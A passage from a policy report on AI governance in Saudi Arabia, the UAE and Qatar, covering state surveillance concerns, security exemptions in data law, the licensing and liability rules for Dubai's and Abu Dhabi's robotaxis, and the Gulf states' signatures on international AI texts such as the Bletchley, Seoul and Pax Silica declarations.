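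Much of this has an obvious public benefit. Human rights organisations object that the same tools work equally well against critics, and that few institutions in these states can stop the misuse. Their best-documented cases include:

- In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor with Pegasus spyware. Mansoor has been in prison since 2017.
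- In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the UAE government used the messaging app ToTok to spy on its users. The Associated Press found that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder.
- In 2020 Amnesty International found a flaw in Qatar's compulsory Covid-19 app, Ehteraz, that exposed the personal details of more than a million people.
- In 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for his posts on X and activity on YouTube. After an appeal, a court gave him 30 years in prison instead.

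The governments have responded to some of these findings. In 2021, the UAE said reports that it had used Pegasus against journalists and other individuals were "categorically false", and ToTok's developers denied spying. Qatar fixed the flaw in Ehteraz within about a day. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said on American television that he was ashamed of al-Ghamdi's sentence and blamed it on bad laws that he wanted to change.

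These four cases are evidence of what some officials were willing to do with tools weaker than AI. None of them proves that a government used AI to find a critic. Pegasus is conventional spyware, and a person could have found al-Ghamdi's posts with an ordinary search.

AI makes surveillance much cheaper. The Saudi communications minister says the kingdom offers computing at 11 cents per million tokens, according to Ghanem. At that price, a model could process 100 million posts of 100 tokens each for about $1,100. A person reading 2,000 posts every working day would need about 200 years. Staff costs used to limit how many residents a government could watch, but that limit has largely disappeared for written posts.

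The laws on speech are broad, so such a system could flag a wide range of content. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes the spread of rumours, and in 2020 Qatar made false news punishable by up to five years in prison. Emirati rules also restrict AI images of national symbols. Rules against deepfakes can protect people from fraud, but a filter that officials set to find "rumours" may remove accurate criticism.

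### Do the rules exempt security bodies?

Al Bayan's account of the UAE decree-law mentions no exemption for the police or intelligence services, but several limits could have a similar effect. The decree-law covers federal bodies, but Dubai's police force belongs to the emirate. It also excludes tools that only analyse or suggest, which could include a camera system that flags a face and lets an officer decide whether to stop the person. Where the decree-law applies, the duty to tell people about the AI can still be set aside for security reasons.

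The exemptions in data protection law are more explicit. The UAE's federal law does not apply to government bodies that control or process personal data, or to data that security and judicial authorities hold. The Saudi law covers public bodies but lets them collect and process data for security purposes without consent. Qatar's law lets the authorities set aside several of its protections for national security or to investigate crime.

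The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, though it still restricts how police use facial recognition. Europeans who suspect misuse can go to an independent court or a newspaper, while residents of the Gulf states have few checks against misuse, and an exemption removes one of them.

### Judging results from outside

Nearly all the performance figures for these programmes come from the governments that run them. These figures can be accurate, but each needs a definition, a baseline and someone outside the programme who can check it.

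| Official figure or target | What is missing |
|---|---|
| AI agents in 50% of federal operations by 2028 | How the government counts an operation |
| Laws issued up to 70% faster | Errors, and the time left for review |
| AI resolves 95% of TAMM requests | Whether users got the right answer |
| 92.5% of TAMM users satisfied | Who was asked, and how many replied |
| 319 suspects arrested with the help of AI in Dubai in 2018 | How many innocent people the system flagged |

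The last gap could be large. If Dubai's cameras checked a million faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, they would flag 100 innocent people daily, compared with fewer than one arrest a day (319 a year). The real error rate may be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the number of arrests alone.

Outsiders have some evidence. Firms that file licence applications for clients see hundreds of decisions and could compare processing times and refusal rates before and after an AI agent takes over. Researchers abroad can examine government apps, as Amnesty did with Ehteraz. Presight's shares trade in Abu Dhabi, so its accounts give some idea of what governments pay it. If the government disclosed which laws AI had helped to write, a lawyer could count how many need correction within a year of publication.

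Complaints would normally be the best evidence about individual decisions, and a ministry could publish how many people challenged an AI decision and how many won. But few complaints in the Gulf may not mean that people are content, because most residents of the UAE and Qatar are foreigners who need the state's permission to stay, and some will accept a wrong decision rather than challenge it. The courts that hear appeals are also adopting AI. The UAE launched an AI-powered judicial platform in July 2026, according to LexisNexis (2026). Regular checks of randomly chosen decisions by reviewers from outside the ministry would catch mistakes that people are afraid to report.

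## Licensing driverless vehicles

In Dubai and Abu Dhabi, passengers can pay for a ride in a taxi with no driver or other staff aboard. Both emirates require companies to test their vehicles on local roads first, and this process is closer to product certification than any other Gulf approval of AI. Riyadh opened a pilot with safety staff in the cars in 2025, and Doha has held road tests. The fleets are small. In August 2026, Dubai's robotaxis made about 50 trips a day, while Waymo, the largest American operator, gives more than half a million rides a week.

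Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, can drive without a human driver, but only in certain areas or conditions. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

### From application to paid rides in Dubai

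Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 requires two separate permissions from the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA). PwC's *Legal bulletin* (2026) explains that the vehicle needs a licence to be on the road, and the company needs a permit for the activity, such as carrying passengers. The RTA added the technical detail in November 2025, in Administrative Resolution No. 939. Together with a guide to the UAE's rules by the law firm Bracewell (2026), these give roughly the following route:

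1. The company finds a local authorised agent, which supplies the vehicles and supports them technically.
2. It gets an RTA permit for test runs, under rules from 2019 and 2020 that Al Tamimi's *Navigating the Road Ahead* describes.
3. It collects safety evidence. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle has passed road trials in its home country or another approved one, and the company shows that it meets the relevant UAE or Gulf standards.
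4. It tests the vehicle in Dubai's climate, gives the RTA the data and fixes any problems to the RTA's satisfaction.
5. It insures the vehicle against harm to third parties with a company based in the UAE.
6. The RTA inspects and licenses the vehicle, and issues the activity permit.
7. The company carries passengers on the roads and at the speeds that the RTA allows, first with a safety driver and later without one.

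Foreign tests are necessary but do not replace local ones, so a company with years of experience in Beijing or Wuhan still has to pass the fourth step.

After launch, the operator must keep electronic records of each vehicle's movements, repairs, faults and accidents, and cannot alter or delete them without the RTA's approval. It must also install software updates promptly and regain control without delay if a vehicle malfunctions. Children under 16 cannot ride without an adult. Fines run from AED 500 to AED 50,000 ($13,600), according to Bracewell. These sums are trivial for Baidu or Uber, so the RTA's power over them comes mainly from its ability to take away a permit.

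The last step of the procedure is the weakest because, as PwC points out, no single document sets out how a company moves from testing to full commercial service. The RTA could, for example, require a vehicle to drive a set distance without the safety driver intervening, but it has not published such a threshold. Applicants have to learn through discussions with the RTA what they must do before removing the safety driver, and the public cannot tell how demanding those requirements were.

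The law is better read as covering level 4 taxis, and the RTA clearly treats them as covered. The law tells the RTA to choose the roads and zones where driverless vehicles may drive, which would make little sense if they all had to be capable of driving anywhere. But it also defines an automated driving system as one that controls the vehicle "without any human intervention", and Alqaydi (2025), in *The Legal Nature of the Operator's Liability in Law No. 9*, concludes that the law concerns only level 5. On that reading, it would cover none of the taxis on Dubai's roads.

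### Abu Dhabi watches the cars live

Abu Dhabi has no separate law on driverless vehicles. The Integrated Transport Centre, also called Abu Dhabi Mobility, issues permits for them. It coordinates with the UAE Regulations Lab, a Cabinet office that can license new technology before a law on it exists. Applicants must complete tests in Abu Dhabi that cover the vehicle's performance, sensors and responses to traffic.

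In November 2025 the centre issued the region's first two permits for commercial driverless taxis at level 4. One went to WeRide, a Chinese company that offers its cars through Uber, and the other to AutoGo, a local company that uses Baidu's Apollo Go cars.

The centre then monitors the vehicles in real time on a digital platform that logs incidents and violations. In principle, this is stricter than relying on the operator's reports, because a company cannot leave out an embarrassing incident. Abu Dhabi's regulator therefore probably has better safety data than anyone else in the Gulf.

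Both emirates' systems are supposed to fit under a federal law that is still incomplete. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (14) of 2024 On Traffic Regulation* (2024) requires an applicant for a driving licence to be a natural person of at least 17, so software cannot qualify. Article 43 instead leaves the inspection, registration and licensing of self-driving vehicles to a Cabinet decision.

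The law took effect on 29 March 2025, and the Cabinet had six months to issue its general regulations. In August 2026, more than ten months after that deadline, Bracewell still listed both the regulations and the Cabinet decision as forthcoming. Older rules remain valid where they do not conflict with the law, so existing permits remain valid for now. But the Cabinet could later set requirements that a company already licensed in Dubai or Abu Dhabi does not meet.

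Ras Al Khaimah, a smaller emirate, passed its own law in January 2026, which requires vehicles to switch to a safe mode when they cannot continue by themselves. A company that wants to carry passengers across the whole country may therefore have to deal with several regulators, even though Dubai and Abu Dhabi are little more than an hour apart by road.

### Pilots in Riyadh and Doha

The Saudi Transport General Authority opened a 12-month pilot in Riyadh in July 2025 with WeRide, Uber and AiDriver. The cars ran between 13 stops at seven sites, including the airport and a university, and each carried a safety officer. WeRide and Uber opened rides to the public that October. The interior ministry, SDAIA, the mapping authority and the Saudi standards body also took part, so an operator in Riyadh must satisfy more authorities than one in Dubai.

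Permission to join a pilot with staff aboard does not allow a company to run cars without staff. The original 12 months ended in July 2026, so a new applicant should ask the authority which rules now apply and under what conditions it would let the safety officer leave the car.

In Qatar, the Ministry of Transport is in charge of driverless vehicles. It announced a five-year strategy for them in 2023, but the strategy does not itself license any. Mowasalat, the state transport company, began road tests in Doha in 2025 with Pony.ai, another Chinese developer. Other foreign companies would probably find it easiest to enter Qatar by partnering with Mowasalat too.

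| | Dubai | Abu Dhabi | Riyadh | Doha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Roads and Transport Authority | Abu Dhabi Mobility | Transport General Authority | Ministry of Transport |
| **Permission** | Vehicle licence and activity permit | Operating permit | Pilot permit (2025) | Approval for trials |
| **Tests** | Trials abroad, then in Dubai | Performance, sensors and traffic response | Supervised rides between fixed stops | Road tests with staff aboard |
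| **Data** | Protected records; more on request | Live feed to the regulator | Set by the pilot's terms | Set by the trial's terms |
| **Insurance** | UAE insurer, full civil liability | UAE insurer, full civil liability | Compulsory motor cover | Compulsory motor cover |
| **Who pays first after a crash** | The operator, by a specific law | Depends on general civil law | Depends on general civil law | Depends on general civil law |

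Cars in all four cities are subject to the common technical standards of the Gulf Standardization Organization, to which all three states belong. New models need a certificate of conformity before sale. The standards mainly cover features such as brakes, tyres, lights and crash protection. A car can meet all of them and still respond wrongly to a pedestrian, so evidence about the driving software has to come from the road tests.

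### Who pays after a crash?

In Dubai, a local company called New Horizon runs Baidu's robotaxis on Uber's platform, Al Bayan reports. If a robotaxi booked through Uber hit a cyclist, the cyclist could easily spend years finding out which of the three companies was at fault.

Under Article 14 of Dubai's law, the operator pays for the damage and can then recover the money from whoever caused it. The Roads and Transport Authority is never liable. The operator must report the accident immediately. The UAE's federal traffic law forbids insurers to include terms that reduce cover for death, injury or damage.

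But the cyclist still has to know who the operator is. The law defines the operator as anyone the RTA has authorised to carry out the activity, including the vehicle's owner. Alqaydi finds this too vague, because it could describe an owner, an agent or a leasing company. The operator in this example is most likely New Horizon, but the RTA could remove the doubt by publishing the operator's name for each licensed fleet.

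Lawyers also disagree about the operator's defences. Alqaydi argues that an operator has to pay even if a sudden natural event or another person's act caused the crash, because the special rule overrides the general civil code. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Dubai issues new law to regulate autonomous vehicles* (2023) says an operator can still dispute what caused the damage. If a lorry pushes the robotaxi into the cyclist, New Horizon pays first on Alqaydi's reading, but on Norton Rose Fulbright's it could argue that the lorry caused the injury. Alqaydi's reading fits the wording better, since the operator's right to recover the money would matter much less if it could refuse to pay.

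New Horizon would then have to prove that Baidu was at fault to recover the money from it. Much of the evidence would be in logs that Baidu's engineers understand best. A fleet company should therefore insist on access to such logs in its contract.

In Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, the cyclist would rely more on general civil law, which makes whoever controls a dangerous object pay for the harm it causes. With an ordinary car, that is usually the driver. Alqaydi doubts that the rule works for driverless cars, because the passenger, the fleet company and the software developer can each deny having had control. Compulsory insurance should still pay many victims, but a large claim could lead to a long dispute over who is liable, which Dubai's Article 14 largely avoids.

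Criminal responsibility is unresolved in Dubai too. The federal traffic law punishes a person who causes a death through "his own fault" with prison, a fine of at least AED 50,000, or both. If a driverless vehicle killed someone, prosecutors would have to find a person whose own negligence led to the death, such as a manager who ignored a warning about the software.

### 144 cars and a target of 25%

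Dubai once expected to have far more robotaxis by now. In 2023, Norton Rose Fulbright cited a plan for about 4,000 autonomous vehicles by 2030. The RTA had agreed that number with the American company Cruise. Cruise lost its Californian permits later in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and gave up robotaxis in 2024. Dubai then turned to Chinese developers.

WeRide began a public pilot with Uber in December 2025 (Dubai Media Office, *RTA Launches Pilot Autonomous Robotaxi Service in Collaboration with WeRide and Uber*). Baidu's Apollo Go started commercial service in March 2026, and by August Uber customers could book one of its cars with nobody else inside (Gokulan, 2026, *No driver, no problem?*). Xia (2026) reported for China's state news agency, in *Letter from Mideast*, that Pony.ai planned to start commercial rides before the end of the year.

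| City | Technology | Vehicles | Rides | Areas | Staff aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai (August 2026) | Baidu, WeRide, Pony.ai | 144, of which 48 active | 7,613 in total; about 50 a day | Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim, for Baidu on Uber | None in Baidu's cars on Uber |
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide, Baidu | – | About 30,000 in total by mid-2025 | Yas Island, Saadiyat Island, airport | Not required under the permits of November 2025 |
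| Riyadh (2025 pilot) | WeRide, AiDriver | – | – | Seven sites | Yes |
| Doha (2025 tests) | Pony.ai | – | – | – | Yes |

Xia reports that WeRide alone had more than 200 robotaxis across the Middle East by September 2026. The company said the region was already profitable.

Dubai's own figures suggest a less commercial service. The 48 active cars made about one trip a day each. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 m km, 97% satisfaction* presents the distance and the number of trips as signs of growing public confidence, but they work out to 525 kilometres per passenger trip. If an average trip is 10 kilometres, the cars carried paying or pilot passengers for about 2% of the distance and covered the rest while testing, mapping or driving empty. Abu Dhabi's early count was 30,000 trips over 430,000 kilometres, or 14 kilometres a trip (Zawya's *30,000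 completed autonomous vehicle trips in the Emirate of Abu Dhabi*). That is a plausible distance for a taxi ride, though Abu Dhabi may have left out its test driving.

The August figures are from the day Uber began offering Baidu's cars, so the number of rides has probably risen since. Uber plans to spend AED 184 million ($50 million) over two years expanding driverless services in Dubai, according to Emarat Al Youm's *حمدان بن محمد يطلع على خطط "أوبر" لاستثمار 184 مليون درهم* (2026). The expansion should bring rides to the city centre and the financial district by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026).

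Dubai wants a quarter of all trips to be driverless by 2030. Public transport, taxis and shared vehicles carry 1.9 million passengers a day, a quarter of which is 475,000. In 2025, Baidu agreed with the RTA to have at least 1,000 vehicles in Dubai by 2028. If 1,000 vehicles each made 20 trips a day, they would make 20,000 trips and carry only 1% to 2% of the 1.9 million passengers, even if many rides carried two people.

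The RTA counts autonomous journeys "across various modes of transport" toward the target, so robotaxis do not have to meet it alone. The Dubai Metro has run without drivers since 2009 and carries more than a third of public transport passengers, which would already be enough to meet the target if it covered only public transport.

The target is very ambitious if "all trips" includes private car trips, as the words suggest. If Dubai's 4 million residents each make 2.5 trips a day, a quarter of those trips is 2.5 million, of which the Metro provides perhaps 700,000. Robotaxis, buses and new train lines would have to provide the other 1.8 million within about four years. Abu Dhabi aims to reach the same percentage by 2040.

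### What the public can learn about safety

Gulf authorities have published distances, numbers of rides and satisfaction scores, but these are weak evidence of safety. Dubai's 97% satisfaction rate measures whether passengers enjoyed the ride. Passengers may not notice when the car comes too close to a cyclist, and cyclists are not surveyed.

An Abu Dhabi official said there had been "no incidents reported so far" on the emirate's early autonomous vehicle trips (*Abu Dhabi completes 30,000 autonomous vehicle trips*). This is reassuring but hard to interpret, because "incidents" might exclude minor collisions, sudden braking or cases in which a safety driver took over just in time.

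The Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches commercial operations involving autonomous taxis* credited the operator's worldwide fleet with more than 150 million kilometres of "safe driving". "Safe" cannot mean free of accidents here, because in August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in the Chinese city of Chongqing.

Four million kilometres is also too short a distance to show much about deaths. At the American rate of about 0.75 deaths per 100 million kilometres, human drivers would cause an average of 0.03 deaths over that distance. Even a system several times more dangerous than a human driver would probably record none. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet would need to drive about 400 million kilometres without a death before an observer could be 95% confident that it was safer than those drivers. Safety drivers were also aboard for part of Dubai's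 distance and may have prevented crashes.

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million kilometres) and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but American regulators publish the crash reports that companies must file, so other researchers can check at least part of it.

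Waymo's failures are also public. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

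Waymo gets more bad headlines than the Gulf's robotaxis, probably because it drives far more and the public hears about its mistakes, rather than because it is more dangerous. If the RTA quietly closed a road to Baidu's cars after a near miss, few people outside the company would know.

The Gulf system has one clear advantage: Dubai and Abu Dhabi check more before launch than the United States does. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software before it goes on the road. However, Americans can find out more about the vehicles after launch.

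Gulf regulators could publish crash data with little extra work, since Abu Dhabi already logs incidents live and Dubai already requires the records. The most useful figures would be driverless kilometres travelled, every collision with a short description, and every suspension. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so even Dubai's small fleet could soon produce meaningful numbers. Insurers could also compare robotaxis with ordinary taxis, because they must cover an operator's full liability and so will know how often robotaxis lead to claims.

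### Heat, dust and roadworks

The local tests in Dubai matter because the climate differs from that of most cities where these cars were trained. In August the temperature at noon approaches 50°C (People's Daily Online, *中国の自動運転タクシー、UAEに進出*, 2026). A robotaxi has to cool both its passengers and its computers, which also produce heat. Baidu told Xia that Chinese companies had adapted their systems to the UAE's climate and roads, but it gave no test results.

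Dust may be the harder problem. Baidu's car has more than 40 sensors, including cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light (Government of Dubai). Dust can cover a camera lens, and in a sandstorm the particles scatter the laser light. Radar works better in dust but produces a coarser picture. A car programmed to be cautious would slow down and stop, which is safe on a quiet street in Jumeirah but could be dangerous on a fast road when the drivers behind it can barely see.

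A month of tests in January would reveal little about how driverless vehicles cope with heat and dust. Dubai's rules require proof of safety "under local climatic conditions", so the RTA could insist on tests through a full summer and in blowing dust. It could then publish the temperature and visibility at which each vehicle model must stop operating. That would also help passengers judge whether a robotaxi is likely to leave them waiting in the heat.

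Dubai's streets change quickly as well. Before the launch, the authorities planned to use more than 60 cars to map the roads and to open 65 pilot zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Over 60 cars for road mapping, 65 pilot zones*. A detailed map helps a car distinguish permanent features from new ones, but it becomes a weakness if the car still relies on it after workers have closed a lane. The incidents in Chongqing and California both involved construction sites, so Gulf regulators should test driverless cars heavily around them.

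### Chinese companies and their maps

All three developers supplying Dubai's robotaxis are Chinese. Uber provides the app and some of the money, but not the driving system. In the UAE's data centres, by contrast, G42 removed Chinese equipment to get American chips. A US rule from January 2025 also bans companies from selling new passenger cars in the United States with Chinese automated-driving software, starting with the 2027 model year.

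A robotaxi's cameras record faces, number plates and buildings, and its maps are accurate to within centimetres. Data from a fleet that drives the same streets every day could reveal new barriers or unusual traffic at a government building. Iran's attacks in 2026 made that information more sensitive than it was when Dubai chose its suppliers. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

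Dubai's law provides some protection by letting an operator use the data it collects only for purposes related to running the vehicles, unless the RTA agrees to another use. But improving the driving software is arguably such a purpose, and the engineers who do it may be in Beijing or Guangzhou. PwC finds that the rules on how long companies keep data and on sending it abroad still need clarification.

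There is no public evidence that any of these companies has misused data from the Gulf. Replacing them would be difficult, because few other companies have a working robotaxi and are willing to bring it to Dubai. A practical compromise would be to store the maps and video in the UAE, blur faces and number plates before engineers abroad see the footage, and let an outside auditor inspect what leaves the country. The RTA could make these conditions of the activity permit without waiting for a new law.

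### How close is this to product certification?

A robotaxi permit in Dubai or Abu Dhabi depends on tests of the system on the roads where it will operate. The regulator can inspect the system again, monitor its performance and take it off the road. The Dubai AI Seal, by comparison, requires no product test. Regulators can demand more of robotaxis partly because collisions are obvious, which makes driving easier to judge than most uses of AI. An unfair loan decision, for example, may never be detected.

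Real certification would also need a published standard that defines a pass. Dubai names the kinds of evidence it wants but has not published the scores a car must reach or the traffic situations it must handle. Without these, two companies could face different demands, and a foreign regulator could not tell whether to trust the result.

Software updates are another gap, as they are for other AI certificates. Dubai requires operators to install them promptly, which is sensible for security, but an update can change how the car drives. Because repeating every road test after each update would be impractical, the RTA could require operators to test each update in a fixed set of simulated situations and run new road tests for major ones.

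The RTA has the same conflict of interest as SDAIA. It licenses the vehicles, chooses the routes and investigates complaints, and it is also responsible for reaching the 25% target. Abu Dhabi Mobility also promotes the technology it approves. In aviation, many countries address the conflict between safety and growth by having a separate body investigate accidents. The UAE could likewise have a body with no target to meet investigate driverless car accidents.

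## Taking part in international AI governance

The UAE has signed a text at each of the four AI summits held since 2023, Saudi Arabia at three of them and Qatar at none. The UAE and Qatar have signed all three American-led pacts on AI supply chains since January 2026, while Saudi Arabia does not appear to have signed any. Saudi Arabia and Qatar therefore appear not to have signed any of the same texts. None of the seven texts is binding, but signing one shows which other governments a country wants to be associated with.

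### What each state has signed

A dash in this table means no signature or role is known. It does not mean the state refused, since some organisers invited only a few dozen countries.

| Date | Text or body | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | – |
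| November 2023 | UN vote on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Did not abstain or oppose |
| November 2023 | UNESCO-backed AI ethics centre | Host, in Riyadh | – | – |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Signed | – |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Named an expert | Named an expert | – |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | – | Signed | – |
| July 2025 | BRICS statement on AI governance | – | Joined as a member | – |
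| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| January 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | – | Signed, 14 January | Signed, 12 January |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | – |
| June 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunities | – | Signed | Signed |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | – | – | – |
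| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | – | Signed | Signed |
| June 2027 | Geneva summit | – | Partner of the Swiss hosts | – |
| 2028 | Next AI summit | – | Host | – |

The earlier summit texts deal with frontier risk. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are among the 28 countries listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Six months later in Seoul, ministers from both countries went further, agreeing that a model could pose severe risks if it helped someone outside a government to build chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the 27 countries in the Seoul agreement also aimed to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready to discuss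 at the next summit, in France. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute made separate company commitments at the Seoul summit.

A smaller group had signed a leaders' declaration in Seoul the day before. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ten countries and the European Union, none of them in the Gulf. News reports sometimes confuse the two texts, so a report that a Gulf state signed "the Seoul declaration" may be referring to the other one.

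The Paris summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not include the thresholds. It only mentions the voluntary commitments from Seoul, then covers access, jobs and energy. The UAE signed it, along with China, France and India. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The New Delhi summit produced the broadest and weakest text. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Almost every initiative in it is explicitly voluntary, and on safety it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". Because the United States, China and Iran could all accept the text, endorsing it reveals little about the other signatories' positions. Qatar's absence from the list is more surprising than its absence at Bletchley, because so many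 states of its size endorsed the New Delhi text.

### The UN, UNESCO and military AI

All three states were among the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, that adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Saudi Arabia then set up the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics in Riyadh, and UNESCO approved it in 2023 as a centre under its auspices. Such centres use UNESCO's name, but the host country pays for them and they are legally separate from the agency. The arrangement gives the kingdom standing in debates on AI ethics without giving UNESCO any power over SDAIA.

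In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed both. Members of the new panel serve as individuals, so a Gulf expert on it would not represent a government.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE each named an expert to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. This let them comment on drafts about dangerous capabilities. The Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD, had no Gulf state among its founders in 2020, but its membership has grown, and the OECD's current list may now include Gulf states.

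Saudi Arabia and the UAE have been more cautious than the United States about supporting UN action on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. In November 2023 a UN committee voted on the first resolution about these weapons. The United States voted for it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained, as did China, Iran, Israel and Turkey, even though the resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect countries' views. Both Gulf states buy military drones, and the UAE also makes them.

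### Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028

The UAE will host the AI summit in 2028. It will also co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva, according to a state news agency report carried by Aletihad, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). The Swiss describe the UAE's role in Geneva more modestly. Their president called the UAE a partner with which Switzerland would work closely, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' page *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027, does not mention the UAE.

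A summit's host has influence because it writes the first draft of the text and decides which topics get a session. Britain's summit focused on catastrophic risk, and India's on access to AI. The UAE could use its 2028 summit to revive the work on thresholds that it agreed to in Seoul. It would have more credibility if the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute had published its overdue safety framework by then.

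### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports that the Trump administration cited growing risks from "coercive dependencies". In practice, this mostly means dependence on China for minerals and components. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

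Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica within a month or so. At Qatar's signing, US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg welcomed the country to "the alliance" and praised its shift from energy supplier to computing hub, Qatar News Agency reported. Two days later he was in Abu Dhabi for the UAE's signing, which the country's foreign trade minister attended, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* reports that Helberg wants the region to move from security built on hydrocarbons to "silicon statecraft". Gulf rulers also hope that their data centres will help keep their countries secure, as oil and gas have.

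By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's total of 25 if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

Another 10 or so governments have signed only the Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, a looser text about spreading AI and building digital infrastructure. It came out of a summit in Washington in June and has 35 signatories. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* lists those three Gulf states as signatories and notes that the Emirati delegation included G42, Core42 and MGX. Two weeks after the summit, the July export rule favoured all three states.

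The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 has the most substance. Ten governments signed it, including the UAE and Qatar. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives its main parts:

1. The signatories define "sensitive technologies" as goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile party a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
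2. They define "critical infrastructure" as the ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms on which the supply chain depends.
3. They agree to work together to protect both, and call for stronger enforcement of their own national rules.
4. They propose five working groups, on policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security.

Suppose servers for a Gulf data centre arrive at a container port in Dubai. Under the declaration, the UAE should protect the chips as a sensitive technology, the port as critical infrastructure, and the port's customs records, because a smuggler who could read them would know which containers to steal. But the UAE chooses how to protect them, and the other signatories cannot penalise it if it does a poor job.

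Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. The US State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be less than 1% of the cost of Stargate UAE. The department hopes that sovereign wealth funds will contribute, so Gulf states may end up financing Pax Silica as well as belonging to it.

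Critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean accepts much of this but still considers the initiative well placed to coordinate technology policy. The lack of obligations probably appeals to Gulf members. The San Francisco text does not name China, and the UAE could sign it while the Chinese company Baidu was operating taxis in Dubai.

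### Why Saudi Arabia is missing

Neither Israel's membership nor STC's Huawei equipment explains the Saudi absence well. Saudi Arabia does not recognise Israel, a founding member, but Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel either, and it signed. STC's equipment would be awkward under a text about protecting communications from hostile control, but both of the UAE's mobile operators have also bought Huawei equipment for their 5G networks.

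A likelier reason is that Riyadh gets what it wants from Washington directly. It signed a Strategic AI Partnership with the United States in November 2025, and Humain received its chip approval the next day. As the largest Arab economy and a G20 member, Saudi Arabia may also see little benefit in being one of 25 signatories to an American text. Staying out may have since become a greater disadvantage, because the UAE and Qatar both obtained larger or easier access to chips after joining. Pax Silica may not be the reason they did, since the US government cited Emirati help against Iran and had been negotiating with all three states for much longer.

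### China's organisation and Europe's partnerships

China has proposed its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Signing the agreement is a heavier commitment than signing Pax Silica, because it is a treaty that creates an organisation.

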